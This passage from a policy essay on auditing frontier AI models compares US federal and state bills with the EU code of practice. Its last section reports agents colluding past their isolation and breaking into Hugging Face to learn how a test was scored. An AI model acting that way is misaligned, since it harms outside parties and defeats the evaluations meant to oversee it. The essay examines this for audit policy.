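Large developers would need a yearly check of whether they follow their own framework, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

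The licensed auditor would judge whether the framework is adequate, which the Illinois audit does not do. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive the report at the same time as the developer, making it harder for a company to suppress a bad result. The bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the auditor access to staff, systems and documents, and covers models the developer uses only internally. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use or development.

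The standard for adequate mitigation is much less clear. The bill's summary says mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two auditors agree that a model will bring benefits worth $100 billion and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. One thinks the chance of a disaster is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and passes the developer. The other thinks the chance is 20%, which makes the expected harm $200 billion, and fails the developer. No sample size will settle that disagreement, and a developer could look for an auditor who gives low estimates of the risk. The Under Secretary would have to write detailed rules to prevent that.

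The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Its summary lists the Illinois, California and New York safety laws as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. For the largest developers, the federal audit would be stricter than the Illinois one. But a company with revenue of $600 million that had spent less than $1 billion on AI development would face a yearly audit in Illinois and none under the federal bill.

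OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That support doesn't indicate how strict the bill is, since a large company may simply prefer one set of rules to fifty.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply earlier than its postponed rules for high-risk systems. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to do so.

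Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators test these models. The two main exceptions to outside testing are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. No public body licenses the evaluators, so the developer largely decides who is qualified.

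The code is more specific about technical access than the American laws are. Under the code, evaluators should receive the access, time and computing power the test requires, which can include a version of the model with fewer safeguards. This addresses part of the problem of effort. An evaluator who tests only the public version may learn how well it refuses requests but not what it could do if a user got past the refusals.

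A good evaluation is evidence that a developer has met its duties, but it doesn't bind the Commission. Signing the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, because under the Act only official European standards can do that. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to test is probably more valuable than the outside evaluations, because the developer can't choose the Commission's experts.

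### Levels of assurance, and the fear of useless certificates

Audits vary so much that a customer learns little from hearing that a model has been "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish them, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. It recommends the lowest level as a starting point for developers of frontier models, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

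These levels grade the evidence rather than the company, so a developer could fail a very thorough audit or pass a superficial one. Suppose 20% of developers break a rule, and an audit never fails a developer that complies. If the audit catches 30% of the breaches, about 15% of the developers that pass are still breaking the rule, compared with about 2% if it catches 90%. Stating the level on the certificate would let readers take this difference into account, although nobody yet has reliable catch rates for audits of this kind.

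An earlier version of California's SB 813 had levels that graded a company's conduct rather than the strength of the evidence for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described "minimum compliance standards" for meeting the law and "advanced safety standards" for going well beyond it. A company could reach the advanced level on weak evidence, so a scheme that graded both conduct and evidence would be more informative than one that graded either alone.

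Critics such as the Center for Democracy and Technology worry that certificates could protect AI companies more than the public, and the history of SB 813 suggests that the fear is reasonable. An early draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given a certified developer a "rebuttable presumption" that it had taken reasonable care if an injured person sued. The injured person would have had to rebut it, probably without access to the evidence behind the certificate. The enacted law instead lets a court consider an audit that followed the state's standards and give it the weight it deserves.

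The FRONTIER Act would limit auditors' liability. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed auditor only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The rule might encourage good firms to enter a risky business, but it would remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The Transparency Coalition, which supports these audits, compares them to financial ones and points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the fraudulent energy company. Under the bill, a careless AI auditor could still lose its licence and reputation, but would rarely have to pay for the damage.

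There is also a good case for starting with imperfect audits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's existing safety law, argues that governments can't yet write good detailed rules because AI changes too quickly. It supports letting companies design their own safety practices while outsiders verify their claims, which would produce evidence for better rules later. But it also says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. Such verification produces useful evidence only if somebody outside the company can read the results, so AB 1405's lack of a publication rule is a serious weakness.

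### What an outside inquiry found at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

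An auditor who could only query the model would have had little chance of discovering any of this. The behaviour involved hundreds of agents working together with real tools, so testing one copy at a time might never have produced it. Counting the participants and judging their motives requires records of what the agents did and wrote while they worked, and OpenAI controlled most of those records.

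That dependence limits what such an inquiry can prove. If a company withheld some of its logs, investigators might undercount the agents involved, just as an auditor can miss refused loan applicants whose records the lender has deleted. In this case, though, the victim would have its own records, and an investigator could check whether every intrusion in them also appears in the company's logs. Motives are harder to verify, because an agent's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acted.

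The inquiry also concerned one incident, so it can't show how often OpenAI's agents behave this way or certify that they are now safe. But it gave the public specific findings from someone other than the company within weeks. No state frontier law in the US required an outside audit at the time, and the Illinois audits won't begin until 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could respond to a serious incident by ordering a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed auditor with a right to the unredacted records.
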